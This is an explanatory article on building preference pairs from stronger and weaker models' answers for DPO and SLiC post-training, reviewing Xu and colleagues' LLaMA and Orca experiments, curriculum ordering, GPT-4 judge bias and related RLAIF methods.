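# Automatic pair construction for contrastive post-training of language models

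## How does the method build preference pairs without a judge?

Developers turn a language model into a chat assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, which the second stage, post-training, is meant to fix. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to a set of prompts. SFT gives the model no information about which of two plausible answers is better.

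A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the answers and mark them. Developers then train a reward model on the pairs to give any answer a numerical score, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce answers that score well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that another language model compares the answers.

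Reinforcement learning with a reward model requires training several models and sampling fresh answers throughout training, and by 2023 researchers had found ways to avoid much of this. Contrastive post-training works directly on the pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. The two relevant losses are direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), from *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022). Both still need pairs, and someone or something has to decide which answer in each pair is better.

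In October 2023, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft proposed building preference pairs without feedback from people, a language model or a reward model, because labelling millions of pairs is expensive even when a model does it. They wanted the preference in each pair to be meaningful, and the pairs taken together to agree with what people value. Their paper, *Contrastive Post-training Large Language Models on Data Curriculum*, was published in June 2024 under the title *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2024), in the Findings volume of the NAACL conference in Mexico City.

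### From two models to a labelled pair

For each prompt, the method gets one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. It marks the stronger model's answer as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected, which produces a strong-over-weak pair. Nobody compares the two texts, so the label is source-based, meaning it depends only on which model wrote each answer, unlike the judge-based labels of RLHF and RLAIF.

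For their smaller experiments, Xu and colleagues used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 machine-written instructions with answers from InstructGPT (text-davinci-003). Earlier researchers had published GPT-4's answers to the same instructions, so the team only had to collect ChatGPT's. With three answers to each instruction, they could form three kinds of pair: GPT-4 over InstructGPT, GPT-4 over ChatGPT, and ChatGPT over InstructGPT.

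The method is a form of distillation, the transfer of a large model's quality to a smaller and cheaper one. Ordinary distillation by SFT uses only the strong model's answers, while this method also uses the weak model's answers as examples of what to move away from. The stronger model need not have gone through RLHF. A reviewer asked about this in the paper's ACL ARR (2024) peer reviews, and the authors replied that they assume only that one model is better aligned than the other.

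The method depends on the ranking of the models. Xu and colleagues call one model superior to another if, in expectation, people would prefer its answers over the other's on reasonable prompts. They ranked GPT-4 first, ChatGPT second and InstructGPT third, based on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, an automatic evaluator (GPT-4 in the version they used) compares two models' answers, presented in random order, and picks one. A model's win rate is the share of instructions on which its answer is picked.

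So there is a judge in the background. It ranks the models once, on 805 instructions, and after that no pair needs its attention, whether there are 52,000 pairs or five million. The price is that the ranking is true on average and the label applies to every single pair. Where the weaker model happened to write the better answer, the label is wrong. The win rates give an idea of how often that happens, if one supposes that they would hold on Alpaca's prompts too:

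| Chosen answer from | Rejected answer from | Win rate of the stronger model | Pairs the wrong way round, of 52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | InstructGPT | 95.3% | about 2,400 |
| ChatGPT | InstructGPT | 89.4% | about 5,500 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 83.5% | about 8,600 |

These figures are rough. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, ChatGPT beats InstructGPT 86.1% of the time, which would put about 7,200 ChatGPT-over-InstructGPT pairs the wrong way round instead of 5,500. More importantly, "wrong" here means that GPT-4 preferred the other answer. On 650 instructions for which AlpacaEval's developers had four human labels each, the GPT-4 evaluator agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time. A single person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, so the task is hard for people too. The evaluator also picked the longer answer in 68% of the cases where the lengths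 clearly differed, and automatic evaluators tend to favour models similar to themselves, according to the documentation. Because GPT-4 was judging its own answers, the 95.3% and 83.5% may be somewhat too high.

One reviewer objected to this noise. The authors replied that they consider the level acceptable, that human annotators also disagree, and that a robust method such as DPO can tolerate it. The comparison with human annotators is limited, because their errors go in both directions, whereas errors in source-based labels always favour the stronger model. GPT-4's tendencies in length, layout or tone therefore appear on the chosen side of every pair, even when its answer is the worse one.

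### Two losses, one pair

Given the pairs, training needs a loss: a number that the training procedure tries to make small. Xu and colleagues compared SLiC and DPO. Their SLiC loss is the one that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had adapted to human preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log P_\theta(y^+|x) + \log P_\theta(y^-|x)\big) - \lambda \log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}|x)$$

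Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. $P_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$. The maximum is the ranking term, which is positive until the log-probability of the chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected answer by at least the margin $\delta$, and zero after that. The last term keeps the model near its starting point by rewarding it for assigning high probability to $y_{\text{ref}}$, an answer from the SFT model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Xu and colleagues set both $\delta$ and $\lambda$ to 1.

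The DPO loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^+|x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^-|x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

$P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, scales the difference between the two log-ratios. Each log-ratio measures how far training has moved an answer's probability from its starting value. DPO therefore lowers its loss by raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, whatever their starting values.

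This formula comes from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best model under that objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log (P_\theta / P_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels in that difference, leaving a loss on pairs.

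An example pair shows how the two losses differ. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are negative, so it falls as the answer gets longer. Suppose the SFT model gives every token a log-probability of about −0.4. A chosen answer of 300 tokens then has a log-probability of −120, and a rejected answer of 200 tokens has one of −80. After some training, the chosen answer's log-probability rises to −110 and the rejected answer's falls to −90.

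| | Before training | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −120 | −110 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −80 | −90 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| SLiC ranking term (δ = 1) | 41 | 21 |

For DPO, the difference between the two answers starts at 0, which gives a loss of $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. The chosen answer then gains 10 and the rejected answer loses 10. Multiplying these changes by 0.1 gives +1 and −1, a difference of 2, so the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(2)$, or 0.127. For SLiC, the ranking term falls from 1 + 120 − 80 = 41 to 1 + 110 − 90 = 21. The model has made the same progress in both rows, but DPO's loss has fallen by more than four-fifths and SLiC's ranking term by about half.

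DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma$ applied to the rejected answer's scaled log-ratio minus the chosen answer's. In the example, this weight is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.12 at the end. The gradients derived in *3D-Properties* (2024) show that SLiC's ranking term gives each pair full, constant weight until the margin is met, and none after that. To meet the margin in this example, the model would have to close a gap of 41 log units, 40 of which exist only because one answer is longer than the other.

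With the lengths swapped, the chosen answer starts at −80 and the rejected one at −120. The SLiC ranking term is then max(0, 1 + 80 − 120), which is zero before training begins, so the pair contributes nothing to the ranking, however much better the chosen answer may be. DPO's loss still starts at 0.693, and DPO learns from the pair. A fixed margin therefore concentrates training on pairs with a long chosen answer and drops many of the pairs with a short one. If the stronger model tends to write more than the weaker one, the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to make long answers more likely in general.

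SLiC was designed for a different situation. In Zhao and colleagues' original version, both answers in a pair are sampled from the model being trained, so there is less reason for their probabilities to lie far apart. When the later SLiC-HF work trained directly on summaries written by other models, the loss fell as expected, but the model's own summaries kept getting longer. Training converged when the pairs were sampled from the model itself. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the other models' unfamiliar text caused the problem. They still got a usable model from the direct approach by stopping at a good checkpoint. Their ranking model preferred its summaries to the human-written references 82.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best version trained on the model's own samples. Pairs from other models therefore put SLiC at a disadvantage but can still produce a usable model in summarization,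 where answers are a few dozen words long. Strong-over-weak pairs in general instruction following can differ in length by much more.

Xu and colleagues say the fixed margin may explain why SLiC did worse than plain SFT in their experiments. They observe that DPO can be viewed roughly as SLiC with a margin that varies by pair, $\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)$. In the worked pair that margin is −40, which cancels the shorter answer's advantage. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that neither loss divides by the number of tokens. DPO corrects for length only by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities.

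*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes DPO as a logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, a classifier that stops learning from an example once it is on the right side by a set margin. The paper also defines a hybrid that keeps SLiC's cut-off but subtracts the reference log-probabilities first. On the worked pair, with a margin of 1, the hybrid's ranking term starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the second column. A fixed margin can therefore cope with answers of unequal length, provided it applies to the change since the start of training. SLiC does badly here because it applies the margin to raw probabilities.

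DPO's moving margin has critics too. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, point out that it depends only on the frozen reference model and takes no account of whether the model in training currently ranks the pair correctly. After the training in the example, the chosen answer is still 20 log units less probable than the rejected one, yet DPO's pull on the pair has already weakened to a quarter of what it was. Deng and colleagues call this underfitting. How serious it is depends on how one compares answers of different lengths. Per token, the chosen answer now stands at about −0.37 and the rejected one at −0.45, so by that measure the model does rank them the right way round. (The loss that Deng and colleagues propose in place of DPO divides by length.)

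### From easy pairs to hard pairs

Having three models also means choosing which pairs to show and when. Xu and colleagues borrowed the idea of a curriculum, which orders training examples from easy to difficult. They treat a pair as easier when the gap between the two models that wrote it is larger, because the preference is clearer. An EasyPair has a chosen answer from GPT-4 and a rejected answer from InstructGPT, the two models furthest apart. A HardPair comes from two models that are closer together, such as a chosen answer from ChatGPT and a rejected one from InstructGPT.

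Each training pair is chosen at random to be a HardPair with probability $\alpha$ or an EasyPair with probability $1-\alpha$. In the main schedule, $\alpha = kt$, where $t$ is the number of training steps so far and $k$ is a constant chosen so that $\alpha$ reaches 1 at the end of one epoch (one pass through the data). On Alpaca, an epoch is 101 steps of 512 pairs each. Training starts with only EasyPairs. A quarter of the way through, a batch contains on average 384 EasyPairs and 128 HardPairs. The two are equally likely at the midpoint, and only HardPairs are left by the end.

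Reviewers asked about the definition of a HardPair, which was loose. In their reply, the authors gave GPT-4 over ChatGPT as the hard pair, which differs from the paper's example and, at a win rate of 83.5%, is harder still. They tried both kinds of hard pair, using two curricula that each move toward closer pairs. One keeps InstructGPT on the rejected side and moves the chosen side from GPT-4 down to ChatGPT, so the model finishes on weaker examples of what to do. The other keeps GPT-4 on the chosen side and moves the rejected side from InstructGPT up to ChatGPT, so the model finishes on stronger examples of what to avoid.

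Label noise also rises with difficulty. Based on the win rates above, the share of pairs ranked the wrong way round rises from 4.7% at the start to 10.6% at the end if the HardPairs are ChatGPT over InstructGPT, and to 16.5% if they are GPT-4 over ChatGPT. A gain from the curriculum might therefore come from learning clear distinctions before subtle ones, or simply from learning on cleaner labels before noisier ones.

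As a control, the authors ran each curriculum in reverse, from HardPairs to EasyPairs, with the same number of pairs and steps. Both directions have the same expected mix of pairs and the same expected number of wrong labels, so a difference between them is due to order or chance. Comparing the curriculum with training on EasyPairs alone isolates the effect of order less well, because it also changes which pairs the model learns from. The authors set up a similar curriculum for SFT, starting with ChatGPT's answers and moving on to GPT-4's, because they assumed a small model finds ChatGPT easier to imitate. One reviewer doubted this, since GPT-4's answers may be harder to come up with but no harder to copy.

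## What did the experiments on LLaMA and Orca show?

Xu and colleagues tested the method on models of two sizes. The smaller experiments used LLaMA-7B, a pretrained Meta model with seven billion parameters, and the 52,000 Alpaca prompts. The larger ones used Orca 13B, a Microsoft model already trained on GPT-4's answers, and about 850,000 prompts. Newer models have since surpassed these 2023 models, so the comparisons between training methods are more interesting than the scores.

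GPT-4 judged all the answers. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, it picked the better of two answers. On the WizardLM test set, which has 218 prompts covering 29 skills, it scored each answer separately. Those scores were used to calculate how often one model outscored the other and the ratio of their total scores. Each LLaMA model was compared with two baselines, which were LLaMA after one epoch of SFT on ChatGPT's answers (the "ChatGPT baseline" below) and LLaMA after one epoch of SFT on GPT-4's answers (the "GPT-4 baseline"). Each model therefore has six measures, three against each baseline.

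With so few prompts, sampling error matters. For a win rate near 50% on $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$, or about 3.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 6.6 on WizardLM. For the difference between two win rates, the margins are roughly 5 and 9 points if the errors are independent. The true margins are probably a little smaller because both models answer the same prompts. Results also vary by chance between training runs, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

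### DPO against more supervised fine-tuning

The cleanest comparison starts both methods from the ChatGPT baseline and trains for one more epoch, either with SFT on GPT-4's answers or with DPO on pairs in which GPT-4's answer is preferred to InstructGPT's. Another experiment used three epochs of SFT followed by one of DPO. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Training after the ChatGPT baseline | AlpacaEval, vs ChatGPT baseline | AlpacaEval, vs GPT-4 baseline | WizardLM, vs ChatGPT baseline | WizardLM, vs GPT-4 baseline |
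|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 epoch | 65.1 | 53.2 | 71.3 | 47.2 |
| DPO, 1 epoch | 70.4 | 58.7 | 66.2 | 51.9 |
| SFT, 3 epochs | 72.8 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 48.1 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then DPO, 1 epoch | 77.3 | 66.5 | 80.6 | 62.5 |

After one epoch, DPO scored a little over 5 points higher than SFT on AlpacaEval against either opponent, just outside the margin. On WizardLM, SFT did better against the ChatGPT baseline (71.3% to 66.2%) and DPO did better against the GPT-4 baseline. Both WizardLM gaps are well inside the margin, so they don't show which method is better.

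DPO is also slower than SFT. The reported training time on 16 V100 GPUs is 4 hours per epoch for SFT and 12 hours for DPO, so three epochs of SFT take about as long as one of DPO. With equal training time, SFT scores slightly higher on AlpacaEval and DPO slightly higher on WizardLM.

The better evidence for DPO is that it improves the model even after a long run of SFT. The extra epoch of DPO raised the win rate against the ChatGPT baseline from 72.8% to 77.3% on AlpacaEval and from 64.4% to 80.6% on WizardLM. The WizardLM gain is far too large to be explained by sampling error. Xu and colleagues describe it as a step-function improvement after SFT saturates.

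The experiments lack a control with a fourth epoch of SFT. The authors say the model had converged after three epochs, and they told a reviewer that another epoch of SFT does not help, but they report no figures for it. SFT gained 7.7 points on AlpacaEval between the first epoch and the third, or nearly 4 per epoch. A fourth epoch at the same rate would account for most of DPO's 4.5-point gain. It would not account for the WizardLM result, because SFT's win rate against the ChatGPT baseline on that test had been falling.

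DPO did not work as a replacement for SFT. Starting from the pretrained LLaMA, the best DPO model won 59.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons against the ChatGPT baseline, while SFT on GPT-4's answers won 61.2%. An ACL ARR reviewer thought this contradicted the paper's main claim. The authors replied that they meant the advantage of adding DPO on top of SFT, and the results fit that narrower claim better.

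### Which two models to pair

The LLaMA experiments started from the pretrained model and covered all three possible pairings with both losses. The win rates below are against the ChatGPT baseline, and the second column repeats the rough estimate of wrong labels based on AlpacaEval's win rates.

| Pairing (chosen over rejected) | Labels the wrong way round | DPO, AlpacaEval | DPO, WizardLM | SLiC, AlpacaEval | SLiC, WizardLM |
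|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 4.7% | 59.6 | 68.1 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 10.6% | 48.6 | 58.8 | 33.7 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 16.5% | 56.0 | 68.1 | 41.3 | 57.9 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 over InstructGPT works best under DPO because its labels are the least noisy, but the quality of the chosen answer seems to matter more. The two pairings that do well both use GPT-4's answers as the chosen ones. ChatGPT over InstructGPT comes last on all six measures, 7.4 points behind GPT-4 over ChatGPT on AlpacaEval, even though its labels are less noisy. Noise may still explain the smaller gap between the two GPT-4 pairings, though that gap, 3.6 points on AlpacaEval, is within the margin of error.

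The cleanest pairing, GPT-4 with InstructGPT, did worst under SLiC. No SLiC model beat the GPT-4 baseline, and only one beat the ChatGPT baseline on WizardLM. SLiC handles answers of unequal length poorly, which would explain the cleanest pairing's result if GPT-4 and InstructGPT differ most in length. The paper does not report lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

SLiC has trailed DPO on newer models too. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared published versions of LLaMA-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark with a much stronger opponent. The SLiC-HF model had a win rate of 5.7%, compared with 16.8% for the DPO model. But SLiC-HF, trained on pairs with judge-based labels, improved on its SFT starting point on four of the paper's five measures. Some of SLiC's collapse in the 2023 experiments may therefore come from their strong-over-weak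 pairs.

### Orca

Orca was a harder test because it had already been through extensive SFT on answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The new training mixture had 750,000 prompts from FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, plus the 52,000 from Alpaca and 50,000 from Vicuna, an earlier chat model. One version of Orca got more SFT on GPT-4's answers to these prompts, and another got DPO on pairs that treated GPT-4's answer as better than InstructGPT's.

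| | AlpacaEval win rate vs ChatGPT | WizardLM win rate vs ChatGPT | WizardLM total score, as % of ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 13B | 50.8 | 42.1 | 94.7 |
| Orca + SFT | 50.4 | 51.0 | 97.2 |
| Orca + DPO | 55.0 | 51.0 | 97.4 |

More SFT did not improve Orca's AlpacaEval score, while DPO raised it to 55.0%. Head to head, Orca with DPO beat Orca with SFT on 55.8% of prompts (reported p < 0.01). With 805 prompts, 55.8% is about 3.3 standard errors from an even split, which is consistent with that p-value. This is the strongest result in the paper because both models started from Orca and were trained on the same prompts and the same GPT-4 answers.

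DPO's advantage varied across AlpacaEval's five prompt sources. Its win rate was about 60% on prompts from Open Assistant and from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 56.0% on Self-Instruct's, 51.3% on Vicuna's and 48.7% on Koala's. Each subset has between 80 and 252 prompts, so the differences among them could easily be noise.

The WizardLM results support DPO much less. Against ChatGPT, the SFT and DPO versions of Orca had the same win rate and almost the same total score, and all three Orca models had lower total scores than ChatGPT. The paper's claim that Orca came to exceed ChatGPT therefore rests mostly on the AlpacaEval results.

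In the head-to-head WizardLM results, Orca with SFT has a 55.9% win rate over plain Orca, with 19.9% ties, and the figures for Orca with DPO over Orca with SFT are identical. The score ratios differ (105.6% and 104.8%), so the authors did not simply print one row twice, but an exact match in both wins and ties would be quite a coincidence. If one entry is a copying error, the DPO one is more suspect, because a clear win over the SFT version fits poorly with the two models' identical win rates against ChatGPT. The authors claim significance for DPO on WizardLM as well, but that claim is best set aside until someone rechecks the figures.

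### Does easy-to-hard order help?

The curriculum experiments again started from LLaMA-7B and the ChatGPT baseline. The table shows the main curriculum, which ends with pairs in which ChatGPT's response is preferred to InstructGPT's.

| DPO training | AlpacaEval, vs ChatGPT baseline | AlpacaEval, vs GPT-4 baseline | WizardLM, vs ChatGPT baseline | WizardLM, vs GPT-4 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
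| GPT-4 over InstructGPT throughout | 70.4 | 58.7 | 66.2 | 51.9 |
| Easy to hard | 72.5 | 59.8 | 71.3 | 57.4 |
| Hard to easy | 68.8 | 56.8 | 74.1 | 47.4 |

The easy-to-hard model beat the model without a curriculum on all six measures. This is mildly surprising because half of its chosen answers came from ChatGPT, whose answers had worked less well as training data in the earlier comparison. The result was used to answer a reviewer who suspected that the whole method depended on GPT-4.

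However, the curriculum's gains are small, at 1 or 2 points on AlpacaEval and 5 or 6 on WizardLM, all within the margins of error. Xu and colleagues write that the curriculum can "significantly improve" performance, but they report no significance test. The easy-to-hard order did better than the reverse order on four of the six measures and worse on both WizardLM measures against the ChatGPT baseline. Only the 10-point gap on WizardLM against the GPT-4 baseline exceeds the margin of error, and only slightly.

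The other curriculum, which ends on GPT-4-over-ChatGPT pairs, beat its reverse on five of six measures. The exception was AlpacaEval against the ChatGPT baseline, where it scored 67.3% and its reverse scored 70.1%, both below the 70.4% of DPO without a curriculum. A reviewer complained that the paper did not discuss these runs and that they might undermine its claim. The authors replied that the trend was consistent with the main curriculum, which is true for most measures.

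Order made a bigger difference to SFT. The pretrained LLaMA scored 57.0% on AlpacaEval against the ChatGPT baseline when training moved from ChatGPT's answers to GPT-4's, and 47.5% in the opposite order. Both scores were lower than the 61.2% from training on GPT-4's answers alone. A simple explanation is that the model ends up most like the answers it saw last, in which case difficulty has little to do with the effect of order.

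Xu and colleagues do not report training on the same mix of pairs in random order, which would have been the most useful control for the DPO curricula. Later researchers, using judge-based labels, have come closer to running that control.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of each pair separately. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset, computed the loss on the other half, and called the pairs with the highest loss difficult. With four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, sorting pairs from easy to difficult helped at first, but performance fell once training reached the difficult pairs. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60%, in random order, worked about as well as sorting them, so they credit most of the gain to leaving difficult pairs out. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not stop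 the decline, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main cause. The best share of the data to use rose with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. If these results carried over to strong-over-weak pairs, ending a curriculum on only HardPairs would be a poor choice for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, found more benefit from ordering the pairs. They divided training into stages by the gap between a judge's scores for the two answers, and as a control they assigned pairs to stages at random. On AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ordered stages scored 32.1%, standard DPO 28.6% and the random stages 27.8%. The standard deviations were below 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain the ordered stages' advantage.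 Ordering also helped with human-ranked pairs (27.5% against 24.2% for standard DPO) and with a 70-billion-parameter model (42.5% against 40.1%).

The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they define difficulty differently and Li and colleagues also refresh DPO's reference model when training drifts too far from it. Pang and colleagues likewise found that easy-to-hard order beats random order under DPO. They used DPO on pairs with a clear gap in scores and then SFT on the chosen answers of the 7,387 closest pairs, which did better than DPO alone. So a hard pair can contain an answer worth copying even when its two answers differ too little for the contrast to be useful.

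This makes it more plausible that order matters in DPO, but it does not show that the identity of the two models is a good enough measure of difficulty. On a simple question, GPT-4's answer can be only slightly better than InstructGPT's, and the curriculum would still classify the pair as easy.

### GPT-4 as author and judge

GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers in the best pairings and also judged the results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may slightly favour SFT on GPT-4's answers. When a reviewer objected to relying on GPT-4 alone, they agreed and said human labellers would be better but more expensive.

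Later work suggests the concern is real. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained small student models on each set of answers, and used the same three models as judges. They measured how far the win rate a judge gave its own student exceeded the average win rate two judges gave that student. The relative excess was about 18% on AlpacaEval 2 for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but close to zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the models involved.

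This bias should partly cancel out in the main comparisons, because the SFT and DPO models both learned from GPT-4's answers, as did both versions of Orca. It cancels less well in the comparison of pairings, where the two pairings that did best under DPO were the two that used GPT-4's answers as the chosen responses. DPO might also push a model further than SFT does towards whatever distinguishes GPT-4's writing from InstructGPT's, and GPT-4, as the judge, might score that writing higher.

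Length is probably the bigger worry. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and compared its answers with the same model's ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed ones 64.3%. Asking for detail therefore raised the win rate 14 points above an even 50%, more than twice DPO's lead over SFT in either the LLaMA or the Orca comparison. For a weak model, Alpaca-7B, the same instructions moved the win rate only from 2.0% to 2.9%, but it lost nearly every comparison with either instruction. These tests used a newer judge and opponent than the 2023 experiments, so the exact numbers do not apply to those experiments.

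Dubois and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then setting the length difference to zero. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length requested in its instructions.

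No such correction existed in 2023, and Xu and colleagues do not report how long their models' answers were. The few examples in their appendix raise concerns about both length and quality. Asked how to wrap a present, LLaMA with SFT on GPT-4's answers wrote 86 words, while LLaMA with the DPO curriculum wrote about 265, in numbered steps that would be hard to follow. Orca with DPO gave confused instructions for using a gift bag, advising the user to place the gift "inside the wrapped present".

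When asked how US states got their names, Orca with DPO confidently derived Pennsylvania from a Latin word for "hill" and placed the Pennines, which are in England, in the Appalachians. DPO did not introduce such errors, since the SFT model also answered that Texas takes its name from San Antonio. These few examples don't show how common the mistakes were. The experiments measured neither length nor accuracy, so the win rates don't distinguish better answers from answers that are longer and more like GPT-4's.

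## How does the method relate to RLAIF?

Xu and colleagues describe their work as being at the intersection of contrastive post-training and RLAIF. The name RLAIF covers both who labels the pairs and how the model learns from them. Developers can combine any labeller with any training method, so either choice may be responsible when RLAIF does well or badly in an experiment.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$, with a language model's $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. In the same notation, a source-based label sets the probability to 1 whenever $y_1$ comes from the stronger model.

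Source-based labels need two sources, so at least one answer has to come from a source other than the model in training, whereas an RLAIF judge can compare two answers from a single model, including the one in training.

### Who labels, and how the model trains

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harms. Instead, a language model compared answers using a short list of written principles. The reward model learned from both these AI preferences and human preferences, and was then used for reinforcement learning.

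Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They asked PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, which of two answers was better, then asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results, because the order affects the model's choice. They trained a small reward model on these labels and used REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of the SFT model 71% of the time, and the RLHF model's 73% of the time. When evaluators compared RLAIF and RLHF summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model and having a language model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This worked at least as well, so even RLAIF in its usual sense doesn't require a reward model.

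Researchers were already ranking answers by their source before October 2023. In May of that year, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called ALMoST in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. They had five set-ups of LLaMA answer each prompt. The set-ups used models with 7, 13 or 30 billion parameters and included between one and five example conversations in the prompt. They assumed that larger models with more and better examples write better answers, so they ranked the five answers in the same order every time. After filtering, they had about 13,000 pairs and used them to train a reward model for PPO.

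When Kim and colleagues checked the assumption with GPT-4 as judge, the quality of the examples mattered more than the size of the model. The 7-billion-parameter model with their best examples won 52 of 160 comparisons against Alpaca-7B, while the 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary examples won 39.

RLCD, which Yang, Klein and colleagues proposed in July 2023, needs only one model. It writes each prompt in two versions, for instance one asking for a harmless response and one for a harmful response, and marks the answer to the first as chosen. The label depends on which prompt produced the answer rather than which model wrote it. Yang and colleagues worded the two versions almost identically so that the answers would differ mainly in the intended quality. They then trained a preference model and ran PPO.

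Xu and colleagues discuss RLCD and Lee's RLAIF but do not cite ALMoST. Their method differs from ALMoST mainly in that it trains directly on the pairs with a contrastive loss and takes the answers from much stronger models.

| Method | What decides the label | How the model trains |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | AI judge, plus some human labels | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| Lee and colleagues' RLAIF | AI judge | Reward model, then REINFORCE |
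| ALMoST | Model size and prompt quality, then filters | Reward model, then PPO |
| RLCD | Which of two prompts the model answered | Preference model, then PPO |
| Xu and colleagues | Which model wrote the answer | DPO or SLiC, no reward model |

Researchers have also combined AI judgement with a contrastive loss. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) starts from contrasting prompts, as RLCD does, but adds the model's own scores, because a better prompt does not guarantee a better answer. It then trains with a method based on DPO.

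### What the method saves

Xu and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4 label 5 million examples, the number used to train Orca, would cost $150,000, or 3 cents a pair. Lee and colleagues estimate 6 cents for a GPT-4 label, based on 2023 prices and an average of 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. Their figure covers two passes, one for each order of the answers, so it comes to 3 cents a pass, which agrees with the first estimate. They put a human label at 67 cents, which would come to about $3.4 million for 5 million pairs.

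At 3 cents a pair, labelling with GPT-4 would have cost about $1,600 for the 52,000 Alpaca pairs and about $26,000 for the roughly 850,000 pairs in the Orca experiment. Skipping the labelling saves a lot of money on a dataset of millions of pairs, but it would hardly have affected whether the LLaMA experiments were affordable.

Source-based labels are free once the answers exist, but someone has to generate answers from both the stronger and the weaker model. At the same 2023 prices, a 300-token answer from GPT-4 costs about 1.8 cents, more than half the price of judging a pair once. Xu and colleagues avoided most of this cost on Alpaca by using published answers. A developer starting with only prompts would save less, because with RLAIF they could sample both answers cheaply from a small model, leaving the judge as the main expense.

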